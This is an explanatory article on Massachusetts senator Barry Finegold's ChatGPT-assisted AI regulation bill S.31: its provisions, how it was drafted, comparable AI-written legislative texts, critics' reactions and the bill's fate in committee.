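# Barry Finegold's ChatGPT-drafted AI bill and the reaction to it

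## What did Barry Finegold file, and why did he use ChatGPT?

On 20 January 2023, Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold filed S.31, a bill in the legislature's 2023–2024 session to regulate generative AI models. These are machine learning systems that produce text, images or other output in response to a request. Finegold's office had drafted part of the bill with ChatGPT, one of the products it would have regulated, and he said so in the title.

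Finegold is a Democrat and a lawyer from Andover, north of Boston. He entered the state House of Representatives in 1997 and the Senate in 2011. He left the Senate in 2015 after losing a primary for state treasurer, and has held his current Senate seat since January 2019. Axios' *Massachusetts could rein in ChatGPT* described him as "known to be tech-savvy."

OpenAI, a California company, had released ChatGPT to the public about two months earlier, in November 2022. The chatbot responds to a user's typed instructions, called prompts, and can answer questions or write essays, poems and draft statutes. It already had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day, according to New York Times figures cited in LexisNexis' *ChatGPT Draws State Lawmakers' Attention to AI* (2023); Instagram had taken almost a year to reach 10 million users. Some school districts had banned ChatGPT,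 and Microsoft was preparing to invest as much as $10 billion in OpenAI.

News reports call the bill by two different numbers because Massachusetts numbers a bill twice. The clerk gives a legislator's petition a docket number when it is filed, then later assigns a bill number, sends the bill to a committee and publishes it. Petitions are due on the third Friday of January after a general election, according to *Legislative Procedure Primer* by the House clerk, Steven T. James, and later ones need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to be admitted. Finegold filed his on the deadline, 20 January 2023. It became Senate Docket 1827 and then S.31. The tracking service LegiPlex lists the bill as introduced on 16 February and referred that day to the Committee on Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity. Finegold was the only petitioner until 10 July, when Adam Gomez, a senator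 from Hampden County, added his name.

### What the bill would have required

The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act drafted with the help of ChatGPT* (2023) is a short bill whose full title continues "to regulate generative artificial intelligence models like ChatGPT." Most of the bill is a single new chapter of the state's General Laws, numbered 93A½, which would have come directly after the consumer protection chapter, 93A. Its stated purpose was to protect the public's "safety, privacy and intellectual property rights."

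The new chapter covered only "large-scale" models. S.31 defined one as a machine learning model that produces text or other kinds of output and has "at least one billion parameters." In technical use, parameters are usually the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of the model's size. The bill defined them more loosely, as "any variable or value used to control the operation or output" of the model. That wording would also include settings that an operator changes after training, but there are too few of these to bring a model to a billion, so the looser definition probably mattered little.

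What mattered more is that the threshold measured size alone. A company with a large model and a dozen customers would have fallen under the chapter, and a company with a small model and millions of customers would not. (A Massachusetts bill of January 2025, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate Docket, No. 1909* (2025), used the cost of computing as a threshold instead.)

Any company operating a large-scale model would have had to meet six operating standards:

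1. No use of the model for discrimination or bias against people on the basis of characteristics that state or federal law protects.
2. A distinctive watermark in all text the model generates, or else an authentication process with which a user can check whether a given output came from the model.
3. Reasonable security for the personal data used in training.
4. Informed consent from individuals before the company collects, uses or discloses their data.
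5. Deletion or de-identification of personal data that the model no longer needs for its intended purpose.
6. Regular risk assessments, to find and reduce "reasonably foreseeable risks and cognizable harms" (roughly, harms a court would recognize) from the company's products.

A watermark here means a detectable pattern in AI output that can later be used to identify it as machine-made. In text, the pattern can lie in word choices that a program can detect but a reader wouldn't notice. The standard's stated aim was to prevent plagiarism. Because of the "or" in the standard, a company could have complied without a watermark, for instance by running a web page where a teacher could paste in an essay and learn whether the company's model wrote it. Several news summaries, including the one in Axios, left out the "or".

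A Government Technology article, which also ran in Governing as *Lawmakers Experiment With ChatGPT to Write Bills*, summarized the consent standard in S.31 as consent "from users," but the bill uses the word "individuals." Developers train most such models on material from all over the web, much of it by or about people who have never used a chatbot, and the bill had no exception for public information. Read literally, it would have required a company to get permission from all of those people, which would have made this line the heaviest burden in the bill. It is unclear whether Finegold's office intended this, since in the interviews he gave that month he talked about watermarks far more than about training data.

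The bill required companies to carry out the risk assessments themselves. It didn't specify how often, and it didn't require companies to publish the assessments or give them to the state. *State Senator drafts legislation to regulate tools like ChatGPT*, a student news article by Li, says companies would register with the "District Attorney's office" for the assessments. This confuses the registration provision with the assessment provision and names the wrong office.

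The bill would also have required each company to register with the attorney general within 90 days of the effective date. The company would have had to provide its name and contact details, a description of the model, and an explanation of how it collects, stores and secures data. The description had to cover the model's capacity, training data, intended use, and "design process and methodologies," details that AI companies often treat as trade secrets. The attorney general would have kept a public registry "of all companies registered," but that wording doesn't make clear whether the public would have seen the descriptions or only the companies' names.

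The bill relied for enforcement on Chapter 93A, the existing Massachusetts consumer protection act. The practice guide *Mastering Massachusetts General Laws Chapter 93A* (2023) explains that the act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in trade, and that both the attorney general and private parties can enforce it in court. S.31 referred only to section 4, which covers enforcement by the attorney general, and created no express right for private citizens to sue. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 4*, the attorney general can ask a court to stop a practice and to restore money or property to people who lost it. If the company knew or should have known it was breaking the law, the court can add a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation, plus the costs of the case. Breaching an injunction carries a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation.

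The size of the penalty would have depended on what counted as one violation, which S.31 did not define. If every unmarked answer counted separately, five million visits a day, at one answer each, would have exposed OpenAI to up to $25 billion in penalties daily. If a company's failure to build a watermark counted once, the maximum was $5,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The attorney general had to adopt regulations under the chapter, and these might have settled the question. The enforcement clause was not unusual, since the state's data breach law has almost the same sentence, in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 6*.

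Two brief sections followed the new chapter. One set the effective date as the ninetieth day after passage, which would have given companies about six months from passage to register. The other, the disclaimer clause, disclosed ChatGPT's part in the drafting and attributed "any errors or inaccuracies in the bill" to "its human authors", not the language model. Finegold's office told Axios that the chatbot had added this statement without being asked. The clause imposed no duty on anyone, and because it was outside chapter 93A½, it would not have become part of the General Laws with that chapter.

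### Why Finegold wanted AI regulated

Finegold explained himself in several interviews in late January 2023. "This is such a powerful tool that there have to be regulations," he told Axios. A tool's power alone is a weak argument for any particular rule, and he mostly added a comparison with Facebook.

Finegold made his fullest comparison with Facebook to the news site MassLive, whose article also ran as Governing's *Massachusetts Lawmaker Uses ChatGPT to Draft Bill Limiting Its Use*. He said that fifteen years earlier, people had not realized how influential and controversial Facebook would become. He said government had failed because "we did not provide proper guardrails for Facebook," and the bill was meant to avoid a repeat. He told Government Technology that officials had not been "working with Facebook and other social media companies" on guardrails, and that this time "we can't be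 late to the game." Two years later, he was still lamenting at a meeting of real estate executives that the state had missed its chance with social media, as Van Voorhis (2025) reported in the newsletter Contrarian Boston.

The comparison with Facebook is an argument about timing, and it has a weakness. If nobody in 2008 could see what Facebook would become, a legislature acting then would have had trouble knowing what to guard against, as would one acting on a chatbot two months after its release. In these interviews, Finegold did not name a rule that would have fixed Facebook. Still, S.31's registration and risk assessment requirements don't depend on lawmakers knowing the harms in advance, because they make companies look for the harms and tell the state what they are running. The bill's consent and deletion rules deal with personal data, where the complaint against social media was already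 familiar.

Finegold's most concrete worry was that people wouldn't know where a text came from. In WBZ NewsRadio's *Mass State Legislators Use ChatGPT To Write Bill About Regulating AI Tech*, he described people passing off ChatGPT's work as their own and people presenting its output as coming from a trusted source. This worry was the reason for the watermark, which he told MassLive was "the most important thing."

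Finegold went further after New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on its devices and networks, saying that with a watermark in place "the New York public schools would not have banned [Chat]GPT." This is doubtful. The department had cited "negative impacts on student learning," and a watermark does help there, at least with cheating. But the department had also cited the safety and accuracy of the content, and a teacher can't use a watermark to judge whether a paragraph is true or fit for a twelve-year-old. Finegold's own bill, S.31, also made the watermark optional, even though he thought it the most important measure, because companies could offer an authentication process instead.

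Finegold also raised concerns with WBZ that the bill does not address. He wondered whether the technology would replace people in their jobs and displace what he called "subjective thinking." He thought some of this was inevitable. S.31 has no provision on employment, and none on education beyond the plagiarism standard.

Finegold told MassLive that he did not want ChatGPT and similar programs to "feel like, oh, they're the enemy," and he argued that guardrails would help AI companies as well as protect consumers. In remarks to The Boston Globe that LexisNexis quoted, he spoke of safeguards "that can help this technology grow without having negative consequences." He also imagined residents drafting a bill with ChatGPT and bringing it to their lawmakers, or students comparing notes with it after finishing an assignment. His office told Li that rules give everyone in a new field something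 "to play by." AI companies might have disagreed that the bill would help them, since it would have required informed consent for their whole training sets.

Finegold made much the same case in the autumn of 2026, at a Boston event sponsored by the AI company Anthropic. "We can have a robust AI economy and have adequate guardrails," he said, as Moberg (2026) reported in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*. He said the federal government should make AI law, and that states were stepping in because Washington was doing nothing. But he was now promoting independent audits, a stricter approach than that of S.31, which would have let companies assess their own risks.

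### Why he used ChatGPT to write it

Finegold's reasons for using ChatGPT were different from his reasons for filing the bill. He used it mainly as a demonstration, telling MassLive that he wanted to show the technology's power and the need to regulate it. A spokesperson told Li that the office used ChatGPT to "illustrate its power."

Neither explanation is that ChatGPT would write a better bill or write one faster. Finegold said it had brought the draft only about 70 percent of the way. Other lawmakers were trying it too. Josh Cutler, a Massachusetts state representative, filed a ChatGPT-drafted bill on AI in mental health services at about the same time, and within days Representative Ted Lieu introduced a resolution in Congress that ChatGPT had written in full.

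Finegold's demonstration depended on people knowing about ChatGPT's role in drafting S.31, which the bill disclosed in its title and a disclaimer clause. Without that disclosure, it would have looked like any other technology bill, with a purpose clause, some definitions and a list of duties.

Drafting the bill with ChatGPT supported only part of Finegold's case. It showed that a free chatbot could write passable statutory language, which fairly illustrates the technology's power. It also illustrated his worry about provenance, since a reader who hadn't seen the title might well have thought legislative staff wrote the whole text. But it provided no evidence about data security, consent or discrimination, which take up four of the six operating standards, and for those Finegold had to rely on the comparison with Facebook.

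## How was the bill drafted, and how does that compare with Ted Lieu's resolution?

Justin Curtis, Finegold's chief of staff, wrote the prompts for S.31. The fullest account comes from the senator's communications director, Yvette Sei, in an interview for *Finegold* (Lightfield, 2023), an article on the local news site Tewksbury Carnation. Sei said a friend told the senator about ChatGPT, texting him, "You have to check this out." Curtis had to wait for access because so many people were using the chatbot.

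ChatGPT refused at first. Sei paraphrased its reply as "I'm an AI. It's not my job to write legislation, I'm not equipped." OpenAI had trained the model to turn down some requests, so the refusal didn't mean it couldn't write a statute, and in those months a reworded prompt often got a different result. Curtis tried again with prompts that spelled out more exactly what the office wanted in the bill, and got a draft. Finegold similarly told MassLive that he and his staff had to "nudge" the program several times.

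The Government Technology article in Governing reports other problems. Some of ChatGPT's replies stopped halfway, and some repeated what staff had typed without adding anything useful. The output also didn't fully follow the format of the Massachusetts General Laws. This matters because a bill that adds a chapter to those laws has to specify where the chapter goes and which existing provisions it relies on. S.31 does both correctly. Staff probably wrote or corrected those passages, although the office never said so.

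Most of the policy seems to have come from people. Finegold told WBZ NewsRadio that the attorney general's role, the risk assessments and the plagiarism measures were among the things "that we had to put in." His office credited ChatGPT with defining a key term, expanding on the operating standards and clarifying how companies would register with the attorney general. Government Technology called these contributions "original ideas," but one is a definition and the other two sound like elaborations of what staff had asked for.

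ChatGPT's contributions may still have mattered. The office didn't identify the key term, but S.31 defines only two, "parameter" and "large-scale generative artificial intelligence model." If ChatGPT defined the second, it may also have picked the threshold of one billion parameters, which determines which companies the bill covers. ChatGPT could also have added the consent requirement, the heaviest burden in the bill, when it expanded the operating standards. But Finegold was working on a broader data privacy bill at the time, and Sei described S.31 as part of that package, so Finegold's staff had their own reasons to include consent.

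### The "70 percent" figure

Finegold and his staff kept giving the same number for ChatGPT's share of the work, but they attached it to different things:

- Finegold told WBZ that ChatGPT "got us 70 percent of the way there."
- He told Government Technology that it had supplied "70 percent of what we needed."
- A spokesperson told Li that the draft was "about 70% of the way there after some poking and prodding."
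- Sei told Lightfield that ChatGPT had produced about 70 percent of the "initial draft," and later in the same interview that it "wrote about 70% of this legislation."

These claims are different, because a draft can be 70 percent of the way to a usable bill even if staff later rewrite every sentence, and it can supply 70 percent of the final words but lack the part that makes the bill enforceable. S.31 is about 500 words long, so if Sei's last account is right, ChatGPT wrote about 350 of them.

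Nobody explained how they had arrived at the figure, and it was probably an impression, not a count. It also covers the output after several rounds of prompting, so it includes whatever the staff had typed in. Reporters' descriptions varied too. Axios reported that staff had used ChatGPT for "some of the language," Government Technology put ChatGPT's share at more than half, and Li wrote that the draft had needed "light editing," which understates the work if almost a third of the bill was still missing.

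Finegold also compared ChatGPT to a self-driving car, which works well until it snows. The comparison is more informative than the percentage because it implies that the model did some parts of the job well and failed at others. But he didn't say which parts of the bill it had trouble with.

The prompts and the first draft would answer most of these questions. The office described its prompts to several reporters, but none of these accounts quotes a prompt, and no transcript of the session appears to be public. Without the prompts and the first draft, outsiders can't trace the human edits line by line.

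### Who wrote the disclaimer clause?

News accounts differ on who wrote the disclaimer clause. Axios reported that the chatbot, unprompted, added the part assigning any errors to the "human authors." The MassLive article in Governing attributed the same statement to Finegold and his staff, saying they "made clear" that any errors were theirs.

Sei's account mostly resolves the conflict. She said the office wanted a disclaimer disclosing ChatGPT's role, and the chatbot "kind of took that and ran with it." On this account, staff asked for the disclosure and ChatGPT added the sentence about blame. Axios was therefore right about the errors, though a reader could easily conclude that the whole clause was spontaneous. MassLive was right in a different sense, because staff read the sentence, found it funny and kept it, and it became Finegold's statement when he filed the bill.

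Sei told Lightfield that the AI had "fired back at us," and Axios joked that it seemed to distrust politicians. But the AI may just have been following a convention. People who write books and academic papers routinely thank those who helped them and add that any remaining errors are their own. A model trained on a lot of such text would probably do the same when asked to acknowledge help.

The wording Sei recited also differs slightly from the bill's. Her version has two sentences and refers to "the assistance of ChatGPT." The version the Massachusetts Legislature published has one sentence and refers to "the help of ChatGPT," which matches the bill's title. She may have misremembered, but if she was quoting the original output, this is the one place in S.31 where an outsider can see a human edit.

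The phrase "human authors" is defensible. Andrew Sellars, a law professor at Boston University, told Li that some people think AI output has no author, since no human chose the expression. But he thought that someone who edits an AI draft, as Finegold's staff did, has a solid argument for being its author. He was talking about authorship in general, and his argument would be much harder to make for the resolution Ted Lieu introduced in Congress the following week.

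### Lieu's resolution

Lieu is a Democrat from Los Angeles County and one of the few members of Congress with a computer science degree. He introduced H.Res. 66 in the House on 26 January 2023, six days after Finegold filed S.31. His office's press release, *REP LIEU INTRODUCES FIRST FEDERAL LEGISLATION EVER WRITTEN BY ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE* (2023), included the prompt and the output. The 19-word prompt told ChatGPT that it was Congressman Ted Lieu and asked for a "comprehensive" resolution "generally expressing support for Congress to focus on AI."

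Lieu's resolution was 168 words long, according to Roll Call's *Lieu, Auchincloss boldly go where AI so far has not* (2023). Its four introductory clauses state that AI could greatly improve people's lives, that it is advancing rapidly, and that Congress has a responsibility to make it safe and ethical and to spread its benefits widely. In the operative clause, the House "supports Congress focusing on AI," for reasons that repeat the third and fourth introductory clauses almost word for word. Lieu had asked for something comprehensive, but the text names no agency, company or rule. The title, "Expressing support for Congress to focus on artificial intelligence," nearly copies the prompt.

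Lieu published the output, so anyone can check how much his office changed. The official text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Expressing support for Congress to focus on artificial intelligence* (2023), differs from the press release only in punctuation and layout. The release has one word, "Now," in square brackets, which suggests that someone in the office inserted it. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, was therefore fair in reporting Lieu's account that ChatGPT wrote the measure "entirely."

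MeriTalk was less accurate about the resolution's content. It reported that the measure would direct the House to look at AI regulation, and LexisNexis reported that it called for a nonpartisan commission to recommend rules. The resolution does neither, and it doesn't contain the word "regulation". Lieu had proposed the commission separately, in a New York Times op-ed on 23 January. He also used ChatGPT for the op-ed. He prompted it for an "attention grabbing" first paragraph, got one about autonomous weapons roaming the streets, and wrote the rest himself.

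Lieu's purpose was close to Finegold's. *Lieu's ChatGPT resolution seeks better understanding of AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2023) reports that he told Spectrum News he wanted Congress to better understand what AI is and how people can use it. He also gave his prompt as an example of how deceptive AI can be, and said the output "looks like any other resolution." Roll Call agreed that it was indistinguishable from the work of congressional staff. This was an easy test, however, because H.Res. 66 is a simple resolution, a statement by one chamber without the force of law, and such texts are formulaic. A vague phrase in one does no harm, but in S.31 it could have decided whether a company owed $5,000 or billions.

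| | S.31 (Finegold) | H.Res. 66 (Lieu) |
|---|---|---|
| Filing date | 20 January 2023 | 26 January 2023 |
| Prompts | Several, none published | One, published in full |
| Human editing | Up to 30 percent of the text, on one reading of the office's estimate | Punctuation, layout and apparently one word |
| Disclosure in the text | In the title and the disclaimer clause | None |
| Legal force if passed | State law, which the attorney general could enforce | None |
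| Specificity | A size threshold, six operating standards and a duty to register | General support for "focusing on AI" |

Lieu published his whole process, but only in a press release, so someone who reads H.Res. 66 in the congressional record cannot tell that ChatGPT wrote it. Finegold put his disclosure in the bill itself, where it will stay with the text, but he did not show what ChatGPT had written.

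H.Res. 66 went to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on the day Lieu introduced it. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HR66* (2023), lists no other sponsor and no later action.

### Cutler's bill and Auchincloss's speech

Two other Massachusetts Democrats used ChatGPT that month. Their experience complicates the conclusion one might draw from the table, that a binding law needs many prompts and a lot of editing while a symbolic text does not.

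State representative Josh Cutler produced a binding bill from what he called "a very brief query" in a LinkedIn post. The passage WBZ quoted from the post doesn't include the query. The bill, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act regulating the use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), became H.1974. It would have required therapists to get their licensing board's approval before using AI, monitor the system continuously, and obtain patients' informed consent.

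H.1974 reads like a text that needed another round of editing. It is supposed to insert one new section into an existing chapter of state law, but it contains four, numbered from 1. Two of its paragraphs separately require therapists to tell patients about the AI. Its definition of artificial intelligence includes "reinforcement learning from human feedback," which is a method for training chatbots like ChatGPT and wouldn't help a licensing board decide whether a therapy app is covered. A person probably added the opening line, which cites the 2020 official edition of the state's laws. CommonWealth Beacon's *Does artificial intelligence belong in therapy* described the bill as "co-written" by ChatGPT. A short prompt could produce a bill the legislature would accept for filing, but S.31 is the tidier of the two, and the extra prompting and editing are a likely reason.

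H.1974 also provides weak evidence about which parts of S.31 came from the chatbot. Both bills open with a purpose section that starts almost identically ("The purpose of this act is to regulate" in one, "this chapter" in the other), then move on to definitions, duties and enforcement. Plenty of human drafters use that order too, but the similarity is consistent with ChatGPT having supplied the structure of S.31 and staff much of the policy.

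Jake Auchincloss, a member of Congress from Massachusetts, put a good deal of work into a ChatGPT-written text with no legal force, a one-minute speech he gave in the House on 25 January about a bill to create a joint US-Israel AI research center. He had asked ChatGPT to "write 100 words to deliver on the floor of the House of Representatives," according to the Office of Rep. Jake Auchincloss' *ChatGPT goes to Washington* (2023), an Associated Press story. *Congressman Reads ChatGPT-Generated Speech in House of Representatives* (2023) describes a fuller prompt, in which his team told the model to write as the congressman, in a formal style, and gave it the text of the bill and a press release. The final version took four or five prompts, according to a Boston Globe report cited in Brut's *First AI-written speech delivered on House floor*.

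Auchincloss said the final version needed only one edit, the removal of a line saying he was introducing the bill that day. The Congressional Record's *CEMENTING THE UNITED STATES-ISRAEL AI PARTNERSHIP* (2023) shows two more small changes from the published ChatGPT text. One "artificial intelligence" became "AI," and "Madam Speaker" became "Mr. Speaker." ChatGPT may have written "Madam" because Nancy Pelosi was Speaker when most of its training data was written. Auchincloss didn't mention ChatGPT in the speech. He told the Associated Press that about a dozen colleagues were in the chamber and "I bet none of them knew it was written by a computer."

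The number of prompts seems to have depended more on how particular the lawmaker was about the result than on the kind of document. Auchincloss needed several prompts for a speech of about 125 words, while Cutler needed one for a whole bill. Lieu wanted any resolution in favor of focusing on AI, so the first draft was enough. Finegold's office had specific requirements and had to keep prompting until the draft included them.

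### Which was first?

Several of these texts were described as the first of their kind. WBZ reported that the two Massachusetts bills were the first legislation anyone had written with ChatGPT's help. MassLive was rightly more careful and called S.31 "one of the first bills in Massachusetts," since Cutler had filed his bill on 16 January, four days before Finegold filed S.31. Lieu's office claimed only the first federal legislation written by AI, which could be true even if both state bills came earlier. Auchincloss's staff said they believed his was the first AI-written speech in Congress. Luke Evans, a British member of Parliament, had already read out a ChatGPT speech in the House of Commons in December 2022.

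All of these claims are about who was first to announce using ChatGPT. It had been public for almost seven weeks when Cutler filed his bill, and neither his bill nor Lieu's resolution mentions the chatbot. Another legislator's staff could have used it earlier without saying so, and no one could tell from the text.

S.31 has a stronger claim to the narrower distinction of being the first bill to disclose its AI drafting in its own text. Finegold filed it in January 2023, months before City & State (2023) described the "AI disclosure" on a New York tenants' bill that July as probably the first of its kind. In March 2023, LexisNexis found that S.31 was apparently the only measure in the country to refer to ChatGPT by name.

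## How was the bill received, and what became of it?

The Boston Globe reported on Finegold's S.31 and Josh Cutler's mental health bill on Tuesday, 24 January 2023, and other outlets picked up the story that week. Most of the coverage led with the use of ChatGPT. WBZ NewsRadio, following the Globe, summarized the provisions of S.31 in one sentence, quoted its purpose clause and spent much of the rest on how Finegold and Cutler had used ChatGPT. The MassLive article in Governing also opened with the AI drafting, though about a quarter of its paragraphs explained what the bill would require. The Government Technology article, also in Governing, described the drafting first and then gave the fullest list of provisions. Axios instead opened with the duties on AI companies and left ChatGPT's role for a short item near the end.

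In March, a LexisNexis article covered S.31 alongside AI measures in at least 28 states. Most of those measures would have created task forces, commissions or agencies. The article presented Finegold's bill as a departure because it would regulate companies directly, but described its provisions in a single sentence.

Some of the mistakes in this coverage were harmless, such as WBZ counting Jake Auchincloss, a member of Congress, among the state legislators. The student article by Li made a worse mistake by writing "District Attorney" instead of "attorney general", because a district attorney is a local prosecutor, while the attorney general enforces consumer law across the state. The most consequential error was that Axios, WBZ, MassLive and LexisNexis all reported the watermark without mentioning the authentication process that companies could have offered instead. Their readers would have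 thought the bill depended on a technology that one expert doubted was possible.

Cutler later told CommonWealth Beacon that ChatGPT's authorship of his own bill was "kind of a 'gee whiz shiny object' kind of thing," and that the bill's aim was "more substantive." The remark also fits much of the coverage of S.31. Finegold encouraged that attention by putting ChatGPT in the title, and the novelty probably won his provisions more readers than a plain bill on data consent would have had. MassLive reported that InstaTrac, a legislative research company, had ChatGPT write its one-sentence summary of S.31.

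The recorded reaction comes from journalists, experts and lawmakers. It includes no polls, so it is little evidence of what the wider public thought.

### Andrew Sellars's criticism

Andrew Sellars, the Boston University law professor, gave the most detailed criticism in his interview with Li. He found Finegold's use of ChatGPT fun and provocative, but said ChatGPT's output is often "a bit vapid and a bit empty," and "that's exactly what I see in this bill as well."

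This criticism is too harsh on the registration and enforcement provisions, which specify who must register, with whom, by when and with what information, and let the attorney general sue under an existing statute. But it fairly describes several operating standards, such as "reasonable security measures" and "regular risk assessments", which could go into a bill on almost any industry that handles personal data.

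The definition of "parameter" is loose because it also covers settings an operator picks. A later Finegold bill, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), avoided this problem by defining a model weight as a numerical parameter that is "adjusted through training."

Sellars also said that the bill's treatment of discrimination and plagiarism needed more definition. On discrimination he was mostly right. S.31 sensibly borrows its list of protected characteristics from existing law, but it prohibits "discrimination or bias" without defining bias. Its rule that the model "shall not be used" to discriminate also leaves unclear who is at fault. If a landlord asked a chatbot to rank rental applicants and then rejected people because of their race, the landlord would have discriminated, but the bill puts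 the duty on the company that operates the model. The attorney general's regulations might have clarified this, though it is a large question to leave to them.

His point about plagiarism is weaker. The word appears once in the bill, as the reason for the watermark, and a company could have complied without anyone defining plagiarism. A better complaint would be that the bill addresses only people who pass off a model's text as their own, though a model can also reproduce a writer's work. The bill's stated purpose includes protecting intellectual property, but none of its six operating standards mentions copyright.

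Sellars said of the watermark, "I don't see a technical solution for what they're proposing there." Engineers have since built one, a statistical watermark called SynthID, which Google began adding to text from its Gemini chatbot in 2024, although rewriting or translating the text weakens the signal. His objection holds up better against the bill's call for a watermark in "all text," because a reply of a few words is too short to contain a detectable pattern.

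His objection also doesn't apply to the authentication process. A company could have kept a copy of everything its model wrote and let users search for a match, without hiding a pattern in the text. This would have caught a student who pasted in an essay unchanged, but it would have worked less well against one who reworded it, and a teacher would have had to check each company's service separately. Storing every output would also have been hard to reconcile with the bill's own rule on deleting personal data. So this standard was feasible, but it would have been much less useful against plagiarism than Finegold hoped.

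Sellars's view that a person who edits an AI draft has a solid claim to be its author was partly about copyright. He noted that a work with no human author might be in the public domain. This hardly matters for a bill, because US law gives no copyright in statutes or legislators' official work. Responsibility for the text matters more in practice, and the disclaimer clause assigns it to the human authors, which is consistent with Sellars's view.

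### Other critics

*Let's be smart about regulating AI*, a student newspaper opinion piece from February 2023, called S.31 "an excellent framework" but criticized it as too narrow. The piece focused on algorithms that help decide who gets a mortgage or whom the police investigate, and a bill limited to generative models would not have covered most of these. It also wrongly credited the bill with "algorithmic auditing" by the attorney general, when companies would have assessed themselves.

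In *A Brave New Year*, the lawyers Ostberg and McAndrew (2024) praised the bill's protection of creators and citizens, but worried that AI companies might leave Massachusetts if a public registry exposed their methods. They acknowledged that it was unclear how much the registry would show. Leaving might not have helped a company much, however, because the bill applied to "any company operating" a large model, wherever it had its offices. A company that moved to New Hampshire and kept its Massachusetts customers would probably still have had to register.

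OpenAI, the company most obviously affected, did not immediately respond when MassLive asked for comment.

### The hearing of 13 July 2023

The Joint Committee on Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity heard S.31 on 13 July 2023, along with other bills, according to Akin's *Massachusetts Senate Bill 31* (2023).

That morning, in *Regulate AI?*, Garrity and Kashinsky of Politico's Massachusetts newsletter gave ChatGPT the text of S.31 and asked it to draft arguments for and against the bill to present to lawmakers. The arguments in favor were that the bill would protect privacy and intellectual property and help prevent biased AI systems. The arguments against were that bureaucratic burdens could "stifle innovation" and that the rules could fall behind the technology. The reporters read some of this to Finegold, who said, "I think it's done a pretty good job arguing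 both sides."

He was being generous, because the published arguments would fit almost any AI bill, and the first largely repeats the purpose clause of S.31. None mentions the billion-parameter threshold, the consent rule or the undefined penalties, which are the points a lawmaker would most need to hear. The newsletter printed only a selection, so ChatGPT may have produced sharper arguments that the reporters left out. The printed ones, though, are a better example of what Sellars meant by "vapid" than the bill is.

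Finegold himself gave the reporters a more substantial argument against state bills like his. He said the federal government should set the guardrails, and that a patchwork of state laws could make chatbots "almost impossible to regulate." Garrity and Kashinsky also noted that the legislature seemed in no hurry and that outside groups were putting more effort into data privacy.

The Athol Daily News reported that Representative Simon Cataldo followed Finegold's example at the hearing by using ChatGPT for part of his testimony. He was speaking for a different bill, which would have created a commission to study how state agencies use automated decision-making. He told the committee that he was quoting ChatGPT and read a passage warning that algorithms "can inadvertently perpetuate biases present in historical data."

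The passage was accurate but general, and two other speakers made the point better. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, described research in which facial recognition systems made far more errors on Black faces than on white ones. Tricia Farley-Bouvier, the committee's co-chair, gave the example of parole decisions based on historical data that reflected discrimination. The newspaper quoted no one at the hearing talking about S.31 itself. Its only comment from Finegold was from February, when he said government should "play referee" among AI companies.

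### What happened to the text

S.31 never got its own vote. On 28 December 2023 the committee combined it with 12 other bills, most of them about cybersecurity, in a new draft, S.2539, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (2023). The committee recommended the new draft, which went to the Senate Committee on Ways and Means and stayed there. The official history ends on 31 December 2024 with "No further action taken," and LegiScan lists S.31 as dead.

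Some reports were out of date. Ostberg and McAndrew's article, published on 8 January 2024, described S.31 as still waiting in committee and named Adam Gomez, its second petitioner, as its sponsor. In May 2024, GBH's *Beacon Hill weighing how to prevent campaign season AI deepfakes* (2024) described Finegold's AI-drafted bill as under consideration, but by then only its replacement was.

Part of S.31 did survive in S.2539. The new draft would have set up a board to study and regulate automated decision systems, meaning software that makes decisions or helps people make them. One of the board's tasks was to regulate training data, and the three items listed under that task closely follow three of Finegold's six operating standards:

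| S.31 | S.2539 |
|---|---|
| "reasonable security measures to protect the data of individuals used to train the model" | The same, without "reasonable," for "data of individuals used as part of the training data" |
| "informed consent from individuals before collecting, using or disclosing their data" | "informed consent, as defined by the board," before the same uses and before "sharing" |
| Deletion or de-identification of data "no longer needed for the intended purpose of the model" | The same, with "training data or automated decision system" in place of "model" |

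The legal effect changed more than the wording did. S.31 imposed these duties directly on companies with large generative models, while S.2539 made them subjects for the board's rules, which could have applied to any state or local agency, and any other entity in Massachusetts, that used an automated decision system. This was much closer to what the student opinion piece had called for. The board also resembled the study commission Cataldo had supported, although his bill was not one of the 13.

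The committee also fixed one gap in S.31. Violating the board's rules would have carried a penalty of up to $1,000, with each day counting as a separate offense, so a company could have worked out how much it might owe. The attorney general could still have sued under the consumer protection act, as in S.31. But the new AI provisions had no watermark or authentication requirement, no billion-parameter threshold and no company registry.

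S.2539 also dropped Finegold's unusually prominent disclosure. Its title doesn't mention ChatGPT, and it has no disclaimer clause at the end. Finegold's office had credited ChatGPT with expanding the operating standards, so some of the wording that survived in S.2539 may have come from the chatbot, but a senator could not have learned this from reading the bill.

The wording may still be before the Legislature. In January 2025 Senator Michael Moore filed S.49, a bill with the same title. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (2025) marks S.49 as similar to S.2539. S.49 was before Senate Ways and Means in March 2026.

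### Finegold's later AI bills

Finegold's next AI bill, filed in January 2025, dealt mainly with models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and would have required their developers to hire an outside investigator every year. In July 2026 the Senate passed AI provisions he sponsored as part of a $575 million economic development bill (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). The provisions would require independent reviews of leading models' catastrophic risks at least every 120 days, according to Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026). Anthropic supports them and OpenAI opposes them. The House version has no such rules, and in early December 2026 negotiators from the two chambers, including Finegold, had still not agreed on a text (Mendelsohn, *Massachusetts might become the first US state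 to require independent AI evals*, 2026). The bill will die unless both chambers pass a final version by 5 January 2027. Finegold does not appear to have said that AI helped draft either measure.

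## What are the arguments for and against drafting laws with AI?

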